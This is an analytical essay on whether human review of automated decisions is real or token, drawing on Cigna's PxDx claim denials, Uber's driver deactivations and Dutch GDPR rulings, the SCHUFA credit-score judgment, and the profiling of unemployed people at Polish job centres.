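A very short time per case is good evidence that reviewers did not read the files, but it does not show that the refusals were wrong. If a patient has a chemical peel for cosmetic reasons and the plan excludes it, refusing payment in one second is as correct as refusing it in ten minutes. A long average would not prove careful review either, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

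### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica before publication that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". Asked whether PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" and declined to elaborate. In July 2023, three days after the California lawsuit began, Cigna (2023) issued a press release. It also explained its position at greater length on a web page.

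The company describes PxDx as a way to pay physicians faster. PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that a plan pays for only with particular diagnoses, such as dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D screening. More than 200 diagnosis codes justify a vitamin D test, and Cigna pays automatically if the bill includes one of them. The company says it pays 94 per cent of the claims in the system this way, and that PxDx refusals make up less than 1 per cent of all its claims. Because the review happens after treatment, no one goes without care. Most patients pay nothing extra, since a provider in Cigna's network should not bill them for the refused amount. The physician can resubmit the bill with an updated diagnosis code or appeal.

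Cigna also says that the technology is more than ten years old and only matches codes, without using an algorithm, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It says that other insurers and the federal agency that runs Medicare use similar processes, and that the agency denies mismatched claims without giving the physician a chance to discuss them with another doctor. According to Cigna, the savings go to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

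Much of this is compatible with the reported figures. If 300,000 refusals were 6 per cent of the claims in the system, then about five million claims passed through it in two months. That is possible for an insurer of Cigna's size, so the high payment rate and the large number of refusals can both be true. The percentage does not show how a doctor treated the claims that did not match.

Cigna says that its "medical directors review the claims where codes don't match". The Becker's article *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company as saying that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and is sent no more than 50 at a time. Neither account says how long the review takes, what the physician looks at, or how often the physician decides to pay. A full batch of 50 would take one minute at 1.2 seconds per claim.

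Other parts of the reply are open to dispute. Muney said PxDx had "undoubtedly saved billions of dollars" and was certain it had helped Cigna's own bottom line. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna itself funds most of their plans, in which case Cigna would be the first to save money. ProPublica also rejects the comparison with Medicare. It reports that Medicare's automatic system stops wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds. The difference matters because a purely clerical check would not need a doctor.

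### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Two Cigna members, one of them Suzanne Kisting-Leung, filed the suit in federal court in California on 24 July 2023. By June 2024 there were six plaintiffs. They alleged that Cigna had wrongly refused to pay for their treatment, had breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, and had violated California's unfair competition law. In its motion to dismiss, Cigna (2024) said that the plaintiffs misunderstood PxDx, which it described as only checking whether a member's plan covered a treatment. It also argued that they had cited no plan term that prohibited such a process.

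A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March, therefore repeats the 300,000 refusals and the 1.2 seconds without finding that either figure is correct. The judge, Dale Drozd, took the figures from the complaint, and the plaintiffs had taken them from ProPublica's news report, so the lawsuit and the order are not independent sources for them.

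Drozd did rule on what the policy means. Cigna argued that a medical director had made each decision, as the plan required, because the plaintiffs themselves said doctors used PxDx to deny claims. Drozd rejected this argument, even assuming that he owed Cigna's interpretation the greatest deference. Letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", he wrote, "conflicts with the plain language of the plan". On the California statute, he added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

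Drozd's one important factual finding favored Cigna. Julie Kessel, a Cigna medical officer, had stated in a declaration that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter to the patient, and that no such letters existed for Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, or two other plaintiffs. The three offered no contrary evidence, so Drozd found that PxDx had not been used on their claims and dismissed their challenges to it, with permission to amend. In 2023, Cigna had told Healthcare Finance News that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the people suing.

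Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, because they had not identified plan terms that covered their treatments. The surviving complaint was about how Cigna reached its decisions. No court has found that any PxDx refusal was mistaken.

In its formal answer that May, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied the 1.2-second allegation. It admitted using PxDx to speed up payment and "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary", which makes it harder to present the system as a clerical check.

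Two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, remained in August 2026, when they and Cigna filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers were questioning its witnesses jointly with those in *Snyder*, a parallel class action in Connecticut. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs had until 29 October 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and Cigna had until 11 January 2027 to oppose this. The trial date was 30 November 2027. As of late 2026, the account of what Cigna's doctors did remains an allegation, although a well-supported one.

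### A review or a signature

If the former employees are right, this is policy-practice decoupling. The policy gave the decision to a medical director, but the directors confirmed decisions the software had already made. They seem not to have individually reviewed the great majority of mismatched claims.

The doctors seem to have been following their employer's instructions. Cigna's scorecards counted how many cases they cleared. A former executive who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that he and his colleagues "thought it might fall into a legal gray zone", and that the legal department approved it. Closer supervision would therefore change little. For the reviews to change, Cigna would have to give the doctors the files and enough time to read them.

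Cigna's doctors arguably exercised medical judgement earlier, when they decided which diagnoses justify which tests. A good rule applied consistently may well be fairer than thousands of hurried individual opinions, but only if the bill contains enough information to settle the case. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender, and a bill can carry the wrong code or omit an unusual reason for a test. In any case, the policy promised a decision by a medical director, and Drozd read that as something more than a rule written in advance.

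If the policy requires only a doctor's signature, Cigna did what it promised, because a doctor signed every refusal. Any failure would then be means-ends decoupling instead. The requirement is meant to prevent unfair refusals, and a doctor who signs whatever arrives catches none of them. The signature might still make someone answerable, since the patient's letter carries a doctor's name, but that doctor could say little about the decision.

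The extent of the harm depends on how many refusals were wrong, which nobody has measured publicly. In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House of Representatives committee, wrote to Cigna citing a figure of about 80 per cent for overturned denials. A later ProPublica report makes clear that this figure concerned prior authorisations, the approvals an insurer gives before treatment, and that Rodgers offered it only as a possible indication of what happened under PxDx. A reversal rate for PxDx would describe only the people who appealed, and Cigna had estimated that 5 per cent would appeal. California's insurance department was coordinating an inquiry with other states, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

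One patient's case suggests that restoring individual review might not have been enough to prevent mistaken denials. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a blood test in 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna used PxDx to refuse the $350 bill. He appealed, and a different Cigna doctor reviewed the case individually and upheld the refusal because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, though he probably could not have documented one without the test. An outside reviewer eventually found the test justified, and Cigna paid. A single case chosen by journalists cannot show how often individual review upheld mistaken denials.

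### nH Predict and California's SB 1120

The litigation over nH Predict, a program used in UnitedHealth's insurance business, raises a different problem. The program estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Payerchin (2023) reported in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* that the complaint concerns older patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run, and could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The plaintiffs allege that staff handled individual cases but were pressured to keep their decisions close to the prediction. If that is true, their review had little chance of changing the outcome, which is nearer to means-ends decoupling. If the policy required them to use independent judgement, it was also policy-practice decoupling.

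These too are allegations. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the UnitedHealth suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker lists a scheduling order from March 2026. Posts about the suit often mention a 90 per cent error rate. If that figure is based on successful appeals, it applies only to patients who appealed, not to everyone the program assessed.

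California has meanwhile tightened its wording with SB 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025 and applies to insurers that use artificial intelligence, algorithms or other software to judge medical necessity. That covers PxDx even if, as Cigna insists, it only matches codes. Under SB 1120, a licensed professional, not the software, must make any decision to refuse care on medical grounds, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The older statute specified who must decide, and SB 1120 adds what that person must consider, which makes it much harder to argue that a signature is enough.

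Dababneh and Rentsch are challenging refusals that happened before the law took effect, so their case will not test it. To judge the law's effect, someone would have to compare refusals, and the share that were mistaken, before and after that date. Even if an insurer obeyed the new rule by giving its doctors every file and the time to read it, they might still uphold the same refusals, as the second doctor did in van Terheyden's case.

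## Uber's fraud team and the deactivated drivers

When drivers sued Uber in the Netherlands for closing their accounts over alleged fraud, the judges had nothing like Cigna's internal spreadsheets, which gave outsiders a rough idea of how long its doctors spent on a refusal. Uber said that specialised staff had investigated every case, and the judges had to decide, largely from Uber's own description, whether a person had really made the decision. The Amsterdam district court accepted the description in 2021. In 2023 the court of appeal found it insufficient for three of the four drivers, but it never established what the staff had done.

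### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber messaged each of the four drivers to say that it had deactivated their account for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages did not specify what the driver had done, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the appeal by the law firm BDK Advokati. According to Van Helden's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber* (2021), Uber suspected drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, or of manipulating the app to see which rides paid more before accepting one.

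According to Uber, software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to flag possible fraud. Uber then warned the driver and temporarily blocked the account while a risk team in Kraków investigated by hand. The team's protocols required staff to look beyond the software's information for other facts that might confirm fraud or rule it out. Uber closed an account permanently only if two members of the team agreed.

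The review, as Uber described it, was demanding because it required evidence beyond the flag and let either of two people stop the deactivation. Cigna, by contrast, could at least argue that its policy required no more than a doctor's decision. But in its privacy notice from the same period, Uber told users that it used automated decision-making to deactivate people who had committed fraud. Companies draft such notices broadly, so this one does not disprove the account of the Kraków team, but it does show that Uber was describing the same process in two ways.

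### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It is worded as a right, but European regulators treat it as a ban with exceptions for consent, contracts that require such a decision, and decisions that a specific law authorises.

The condition about effects can be hard to apply. In a companion case in 2021, the district court held that the software matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to meet it. The court reached the opposite conclusion about automatic fines at Ola, another ride-hailing company. The court of appeal later took a wider view. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers among the processes that the appeal court treated as automated decisions. Closing an account is an easier case,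 because the driver loses both the contract and the income. The dispute over the four drivers therefore depended on the word "solely".

Under the regulators' guidelines, a company cannot avoid the article by paying a clerk to confirm every output, even though its decisions would then no longer be "solely" automated in the literal sense. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises the guidelines as requiring that the human step be more than symbolic and that the person who carries it out have the authority and competence to change the decision. According to a passage from the guidelines on Zwenneblog (2022), a Leiden University law blog, a decision falls outside the article if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. If someone only passes on the software's conclusion, the decision still rests on the software alone.

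Uber had a second reason to insist that its reviewers' work counted as human involvement. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the court of appeal limited this right to decisions that fall under Article 22. If the Kraków team's work counted, the drivers would lose both the protection of Article 22's ban and any right to learn how the software had assessed them. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally makes, and the people affected have just as much interest in an explanation.

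### One description, two judgments

The district court ruled in March 2021 that Uber's decisions had involved meaningful human intervention, but it had not tested whether they did. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that Dutch civil procedure treats a statement as proven if the other side does not contest it. The drivers did not contest Uber's explanation of how the risk team worked, so the court accepted it. Gellert and colleagues themselves called the case clear-cut because a whole team made the decisions.

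In a separate case that spring, the same court reached the opposite result. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court held the deactivations of other drivers to be solely automated and ordered Uber to reinstate them. The court gave judgment by default because Uber had not appeared. Neither ruling is evidence of what happened in Kraków.

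On 4 April 2023 the court of appeal (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793) examined Uber's description more closely and held that Uber had broken Article 22 for three of the drivers. Uber had not explained how its staff had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber could also give no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose accounts it had then closed or restored based on the conversation. Uber had therefore not shown that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

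The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, which nobody disputed, and the court found it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

Much depended on whether Uber had interviewed the driver, although an interview doesn't prove that the review was genuine. It gives the driver a hearing, which is one of the purposes of human review, but the interviewer may already have decided. An investigator could also review a case properly without an interview, by studying the driver's trips for an hour, finding an innocent explanation and restoring the account. But contact with the driver is easy to prove, and the court had little other evidence.

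### Who had to prove the review?

Under article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on facts ordinarily has to prove them. The drivers said that no person had really decided their cases, so they would normally have had to prove this about an office whose work they could not observe. After the 2021 ruling, their union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), complained that workers now had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand any transparency about it. The union's statement appears in All Global News' *Uber 'Robo-Firing' Case Dismissed, Ola Faces Algorithmic Deduction Inquiry*.

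A lecture slide on Zwenneblog (2023) asks whether the appeal judgment partly reversed the burden of proof. BDK Advokati's summary fits a narrower reading at least as well, in which the drivers kept the formal burden but Uber had to answer their allegation in some detail because only Uber had the relevant information. Uber gave too little detail, so the court took the allegation as established. On either reading, the practical burden fell on Uber. This seems fair, since the GDPR elsewhere requires organisations to be able to show that they comply with it.

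The rule about unanswered statements largely explains all these results. Uber won in 2021 because the drivers did not contest its description. It lost the default case because it contested nothing. On appeal, three drivers won when Uber's answer gave too little detail, and the fourth lost because nobody disputed the interview.

### What the court inferred from missing records

The appeal judgment is compatible with at least three accounts of the Kraków office. The staff may have breached their own protocols by confirming whatever the software flagged, which would be policy-practice decoupling. Or they may have followed the protocols but had so little information beyond the software's that they nearly always reached the same conclusion, and the review did little to protect drivers. That would be means-ends decoupling. Finally, they may have investigated well and cleared many drivers, but Uber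 kept poor records or preferred not to produce them.

Uber argued that details of its fraud detection were trade secrets and would help drivers evade it. This makes its silence about the rules less telling, but it doesn't explain its silence about results. Uber could have disclosed how many blocked accounts the team had restored without revealing any rules. A company with a working review would probably want a court to see that number, although Uber might never have collected it.

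Later accounts often treat Uber's failure to prove that its reviews were real as a finding about the reviewers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court found the reviews to be "only a symbolic act", and ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* uses the phrase "nothing more than a symbolic act". Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, also presents it as a finding on the facts. The wording that WageIndicator reports is weaker, because a failure to show that a review was real leaves open what the review involved. The difference hardly matters for the drivers' legal rights, but it matters a good deal for anyone citing the case as evidence of how reviewers behave.

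The follow-up proceedings did not supply the missing information. The court of appeal had ordered Uber to tell the drivers which factors went into the decisions and roughly how much weight each carried. In October 2023 the district court ruled that Uber had not done so for two of the drivers, and that it owed €584,000 in penalties, with another €4,000 for each further day. According to the union, Uber had supplied more information about its human review and none about the automated part. The judge thought that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. Uber saw support in the same ruling. Its statement, which appears in *Uber slow on algo transparency* (2023), said the court had confirmed that "our human teams" carried out the review, though whether people took part was never really the issue.

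No one established whether the review made a difference. The appeal was about how Uber reached its decisions and what it had to disclose, and reports of it don't include the number of flagged drivers the team cleared. Some or all of the three drivers who succeeded on appeal may have done what Uber accused them of.

Courts that reason this way give companies a strong incentive to keep records, which should make reviews easier to examine but may not change their results. A company could phone every blocked driver, log the call, have two employees each write a paragraph and still close the same accounts. Bromley and Powell expected monitoring to change procedures without necessarily changing outcomes.

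### The fine of 2026

The Dutch Data Protection Authority later examined other deactivations at Uber and found that no human had reviewed them. It fined the company €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, in a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later. The case began with a complaint by a French human rights organisation on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

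*Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, reports that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those with low customer ratings. The Dutch regulator, which worked with CNIL, found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions and found that Uber had not properly told drivers about them. "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

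Uber disputes much of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and a chance for drivers to dispute a suspension (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently closed such accounts without a human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It added that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions*, 2026). The authority agrees that the conduct has stopped. Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, and is still contesting earlier Dutch fines of €10 million and €290 million that came from the same French complaint.

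The fine and the 2023 judgment concern different steps, so the fine does not confirm the judgment. For suspected fraud, the authority objected to the temporary block, which comes before the Kraków team is supposed to start work. The judgment concerned the permanent closure that follows. As the French regulator describes it, the decision does not cover permanent closures for fraud, so it neither supports nor contradicts Uber's claim that people reviewed them. Whether that review had any substance is as uncertain as it was in 2023.

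The authority says that software permanently closed some drivers' accounts over low ratings, which Uber denies. If the authority is right, this was policy-practice decoupling, provided that Uber had a policy of reviewing such closures and nobody carried it out. Without such a policy at the time, Uber broke the law, but there was no review policy for its practice to depart from.

Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and it appears to exclude temporary blocks for suspected fraud, which may have been far more numerous. The authority has not published a total. It calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, at about 1.85 per cent out of a maximum of 4 per cent, so the size of the fine does not reliably indicate how many people lost work.

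A human check is also hardest to fit in when the block is temporary. A company that suspects fraud in progress has some reason to stop it at once and investigate afterwards. But a driver wrongly blocked for a week loses that week's income, and a later review can only limit the damage. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to Article 22 that could make such arrangements easier to defend. As PPC Land describes it, the new text would allow a company to let software decide alone even where a person could have made the decision.

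### SCHUFA and the weight of a score

Eight months after the appeal judgment, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much software had contributed to a decision, whereas the Amsterdam judges and the Dutch authority had considered what people contributed. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the weighting secret. It argued that it made no decisions about anyone, since the lender decided whether to lend.

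A German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. On 7 December 2023, the Court held that it can (C-634/21), if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, banks refused consumers' loan applications in almost every case where the score was too low.

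The Court wanted to close a gap that would leave the applicant with no one to explain the score. If the score were only preparation for someone else's decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA had made no decision. The lender could not explain it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court treated the software's production of the score as the decision, and did not hold that the lender's own later decision was solely automated. Article 22 can therefore still apply to the score when a loan officer reads the application and signs the letter. How much the outcome depends on the score matters more than whether the officer was present.

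If courts applied the same reasoning to Uber, the fraud signal could itself count as the decision whenever the Kraków team relied heavily on it. Showing that two employees had opened the file would then prove little, and the share of flagged drivers whom the team cleared would be better evidence. The reasoning may not carry over, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A single company that runs both the software and the review can explain the whole process, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller.

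"Draws strongly" is also hard to measure. The Court set no threshold, and a high rate of agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove that lenders rely on the score. Lenders might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because they defer to it, or because their own reading of the application usually leads to the same decision. To tell which, one would need to know what the lender would have done with the same application and a different score. Even that would show only whether the lender was exercising judgement, not whether the judgement was good, since a loan officer who often departs from the score may do so in the wrong cases.

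## Polish job centres and the profiles clerks almost never changed

From May 2014 to June 2019, software in Poland's local job centres sorted registered unemployed people into three groups, and a clerk could accept or change each result. The labour ministry counted the changes, whereas Uber never disclosed how many flagged drivers its staff had cleared. In the first six months, clerks changed about six in every thousand results. This low rate could mean that clerks did not check the results, that they checked but could not recognise wrong ones, or that they checked and found little to correct.

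### Three profiles and a hidden score

The ministry wanted job centres to get more people into work with a limited budget for internships, training and subsidies. It also thought clerks chose recipients too subjectively. Under the new law, the help a person could receive depended on their "profile of assistance".

| Profile | Intended for | Help available | Longest action plan | Share of the unemployed, 2015–2019 |
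|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Active people who need little support | Mainly job placement, other help if justified | 180 days | About 2% |
| II | People who need support | The full range | 540 days | 63–68% |
| III | People far from the labour market | A few optional or outsourced programmes | 720 days | 29–35% |

People assigned to Profile III often got no help, because many job centres did not run the optional programmes. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej* ("Profiling assistance for the unemployed person"), describes the support the law offered this group as symbolic.

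To set a profile, a clerk interviewed the person using a set of 24 questions. The computer filled in eight answers from existing records, such as age, sex and education, and the clerk entered the other sixteen. Each answer carried points on one of two scales, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter or return to it. More points meant the person was further away or less ready. The software added up the points and proposed a profile.

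The ministry kept the scoring secret, arguing that people would otherwise cheat. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog, sued for access and won in April 2016. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) uses the documents Panoptykon obtained, leaked papers and further material from the ministry to reconstruct how officials built the score.

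### What clerks were allowed to change

A clerk who disagreed with the proposed profile could choose another but had to type a justification into the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry's handbook told clerks they could do this if they sensed a discrepancy between an applicant's attitude and answers. The ministry was mainly concerned about applicants who might outsmart the questionnaire. That purpose is narrower than correcting the software's mistakes, and it directs the clerk's suspicion at the applicant.

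Clerks had to conduct the interview, but they were allowed, not required, to change the profile, so a clerk who accepted every result was not obviously breaking a rule.

The clerk's role may still have mattered legally. Until May 2018, Polish data protection law prohibited final decisions about a person based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts and for laws that protected the person's interests, according to *Profilowanie pomocy dla bezrobotnych*. A profile confirmed by a clerk was harder to challenge on that ground, even if the clerk had given it little thought.

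### Six changes in a thousand

The usual figure for changed profiles, 0.58 per cent, comes from a ministry report on profiling in 2014 and a ministry letter to job centre directors. About half of the clerks had not changed any profiles, and in nearly a third of the job centres nobody had changed one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think changes probably became more common in later years. Clerks still changed fewer than 4 per cent of all profiles.

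The figure does not show the direction of the changes. Moving someone from profile III to profile II made them eligible for an internship or a training course, but did not guarantee them one. Moving someone from profile II to profile III made them ineligible for most help. One clerk told the researchers that she made sure homeless people ended up in profile III whatever the software calculated. Whenever the software had calculated a different profile, her decision would have counted as an override and left the person worse off. A higher override rate would therefore not necessarily have meant better protection.

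### Seven minutes and a warning in green

There is good evidence that many clerks had no opportunity for careful review. In 2014, each clerk responsible for these interviews had an average of 234 unemployed people to look after. One understaffed job centre profiled 60 to 70 people a day, at about seven minutes each. According to ministry statistics, the average interview nationwide lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or roughly 20 seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took no more than four minutes. In that time, the clerk had to explain the questions, listen, choose from a fixed list of answers and consider whether the result made sense.

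Changing a profile took clerks longer than accepting it, because only a change required a written justification. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change, and the ministry could see the changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the extra work and the possibility of ministerial control as reasons for the clerks' reluctance to change profiles.

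Trust in the software explains less of why clerks almost never changed the profiles. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) describes clerks who were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to overrule it. They accepted its results for reasons other than believing them, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the limits of human cognition. She finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also shaped how far Polish clerks could supervise the system.

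The ministry knew about the problem early. In November 2014 it wrote to job centre directors encouraging changes to profiles that seemed wrong. A list of ready-made justifications was also added to the software so that clerks had less to type. This suggests that at least some officials wanted clerks to use their power to change profiles.

In 2019 the researchers asked one randomly chosen clerk in each of 190 job centres what they did when a profile seemed wrong. Nine per cent said they never changed it, 24 per cent usually did not, 9 per cent did about half the time, 40 per cent usually did and 18 per cent always did. So a third of the clerks, by their own account, mostly let through results they thought were mistaken. In those cases the review failed after the clerk had noticed a problem, so training in spotting errors would not have fixed it.

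The same survey answers also count against the idea that clerks were suppressing doubts on a large scale. If clerks together changed at least half of the profiles that seemed wrong to them, then fewer than 8 per cent of profiles can have seemed wrong, because fewer than 4 per cent were changed. Clerks may have exaggerated their diligence, and those who never stopped to think about a result would not have found it wrong. But unless the survey is badly wrong, clerks left most profiles unchanged because they saw nothing to object to.

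### What would a wrong profile look like?

Clerks may have raised no objections because they could not see the errors, and the way officials built the score makes this plausible. Most countries that profile the unemployed statistically try to predict who will stay out of work for a long time, and they can check the prediction later by seeing who found a job. The Polish ministry instead used the kind of model psychologists use to measure intelligence, where a hidden trait, in this case "employment potential", supposedly explains a person's answers. Nobody can observe this trait directly, so the designers needed other evidence that the questionnaire measured it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the designers never ran a proper test.

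The designers relied mainly on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that shows only how closely the items on a scale vary together. They adjusted the points for individual answers to raise alpha, which went from 0.395 to above 0.7 on the readiness scale. The adjustments took no account of how much each factor affects a person's chances of work. Speaking no foreign language added 7 points for distance from the labour market, while being over 50 added 5 and being out of work for one to two years added 2.

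The ministry had also decided in advance how large each group should be. It first aimed to put 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III, then changed the targets to 15, 70 and 15. The designers set the boundaries between profiles to produce these shares in their test data. A person's profile therefore depended partly on these targets, and shifting the boundaries could move someone from profile II to profile III even if nothing about them had changed.

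This makes it hard to say what errors clerks were supposed to catch. A clerk could notice that the software had the wrong work history, or that a person in profile III would obviously benefit from a course. But no fact about the person could establish whether profile II was correct, as a medical record can establish whether a patient had a deficiency. Without a standard of correctness, nobody can measure what share of errors clerks caught, and a clerk who spent an hour on each case would still have had only an opinion to set against the score.

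Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that in most of the job centres it inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions, and the suggested answers were open to interpretation. Flaszyńska reports that the auditors thought this made it harder to recognise a person's real situation and could lead to the wrong profile. They were describing a risk and did not establish that many profiles were wrong.

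### Agreement as evidence for the score

The ministry preferred the explanation that clerks made few changes because the profiles were mostly right. In its statistical reports, it proposed relying on the clerks' intuition and treating each change as a sign that the tool had misclassified someone. It concluded that the tool was working because there were few changes and no "mass opposition" from staff. Yet one report also acknowledged that staff avoided making changes.

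The argument is circular if the clerks are supposed to be a check on the software. Their agreement supports the score only to the extent that they would have disagreed with a bad one, and the ministry had reason to doubt that they would. Officials also used clerks' changes as one reason for moving the boundaries between profiles, so when a clerk accepted a bad result, officials lost information that might have improved later ones.

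In a ministry survey in spring 2016, 44.6 per cent of the 327 job centres that responded said that profiling did not help them direct assistance better, and another 21.4 per cent found it hard to say. Nearly 88 per cent considered the list of help permitted for each profile unsuitable. Much of the dissatisfaction was with the law, and these answers don't show that the software put people in the wrong profile. A job centre could agree that someone belonged in profile III and still think it absurd that profile III ruled out an internship. Changing that person's profile was at best a way around the law.

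The evidence that the profiles were widely accurate is weak, but there is also little direct evidence of widespread misclassification. Finding out would have required deciding what the profiles were meant to measure, then independently assessing a sample of people and comparing the results with their profiles.

### Judgement before the score

Clerks had most influence when they recorded people's answers, which a count of changed profiles also misses. The ministry advised them not to show people the list of possible answers, again to prevent cheating. A clerk would ask an open question, such as what the person could do to improve their chances of finding work, and then tick whichever options seemed to match the reply. If someone said they would move abroad, but only for a good salary, the clerk had to decide on the spot whether that counted as readiness to move.

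Some replies matched nothing on the list, which contained more than twenty reasons why a person might struggle to find work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk said that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address, and a lack of self-presentation skills if the problem was hygiene. Others looked for a related difficulty on the list, such as poor health. These examples come from interviews in a handful of job centres, but the 2019 survey suggests that the problem was common. In at least half of their interviews, 61 per cent of clerks met replies that the list did not cover, and 82 per cent reworded the questions. Clerks sometimes skipped a question if they thought they knew the answer.

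A clerk who wanted a particular result could therefore often get it without overruling the software. The 2022 article describes such workarounds as an invisible practice that existed alongside clerks' reluctance to correct the software openly. Clerks who used them did not have to write a justification, and the ministry could not see that anything had been changed. If workarounds were common, the low override rate overstates how often clerks deferred to the software, because some of the profiles it produced were ones the clerks had already chosen. Nobody has measured how often this happened, and the clerks who did it had good reason not to keep a record.

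Applicants influenced the answers too. They could not refuse profiling without losing their registration as unemployed, and with it their free health insurance. The questionnaire eventually circulated on the internet. Flaszyńska writes that some people gave answers designed to put them in profile III, so that the job centre would lose interest in them. These included people who wanted only the insurance and people whom clerks suspected of working off the books. She doesn't say how many did this, but 41 per cent of those who registered in the first half of 2019 named health insurance as their main reason.

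Officials had worried about the opposite manipulation, people giving false answers to get services they were not entitled to. A clerk who sensed that someone's answers did not match their attitude could still change the profile, but had little incentive to move a person out of profile III. People in profile III needed only an occasional short appointment, and one clerk called it "a big plus" that she did not have to take care of them. Job centres also earned bonuses for getting a high proportion of the people they helped into work, which gave them a reason to concentrate on easier cases. When an applicant wanted to be left alone and the clerk was glad to have one fewer person to help, neither had much reason to correct a wrong profile.

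### Which failure was it?

The rules let clerks change a profile but didn't tell them to test each one, so accepting nearly every profile was not clearly policy-practice decoupling. A better candidate is that many job centres never offered the help the law provided for profile III. Another is that clerks often held interviews in shared offices where others could listen, although regulations required privacy.

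Profiling as a whole looks more like means-ends decoupling. Job centres all over the country ran the interviews and assigned the profiles. The stated goal was to match help to individual needs and get people into work, but the Supreme Audit Office concluded that the lack of support for people in profile III helped to entrench their unemployment. That conclusion is about the profiles and the help attached to them, and it is much less clear whether more active clerks would have made a difference, since a clerk who moved people into profile II could not create more places on courses.

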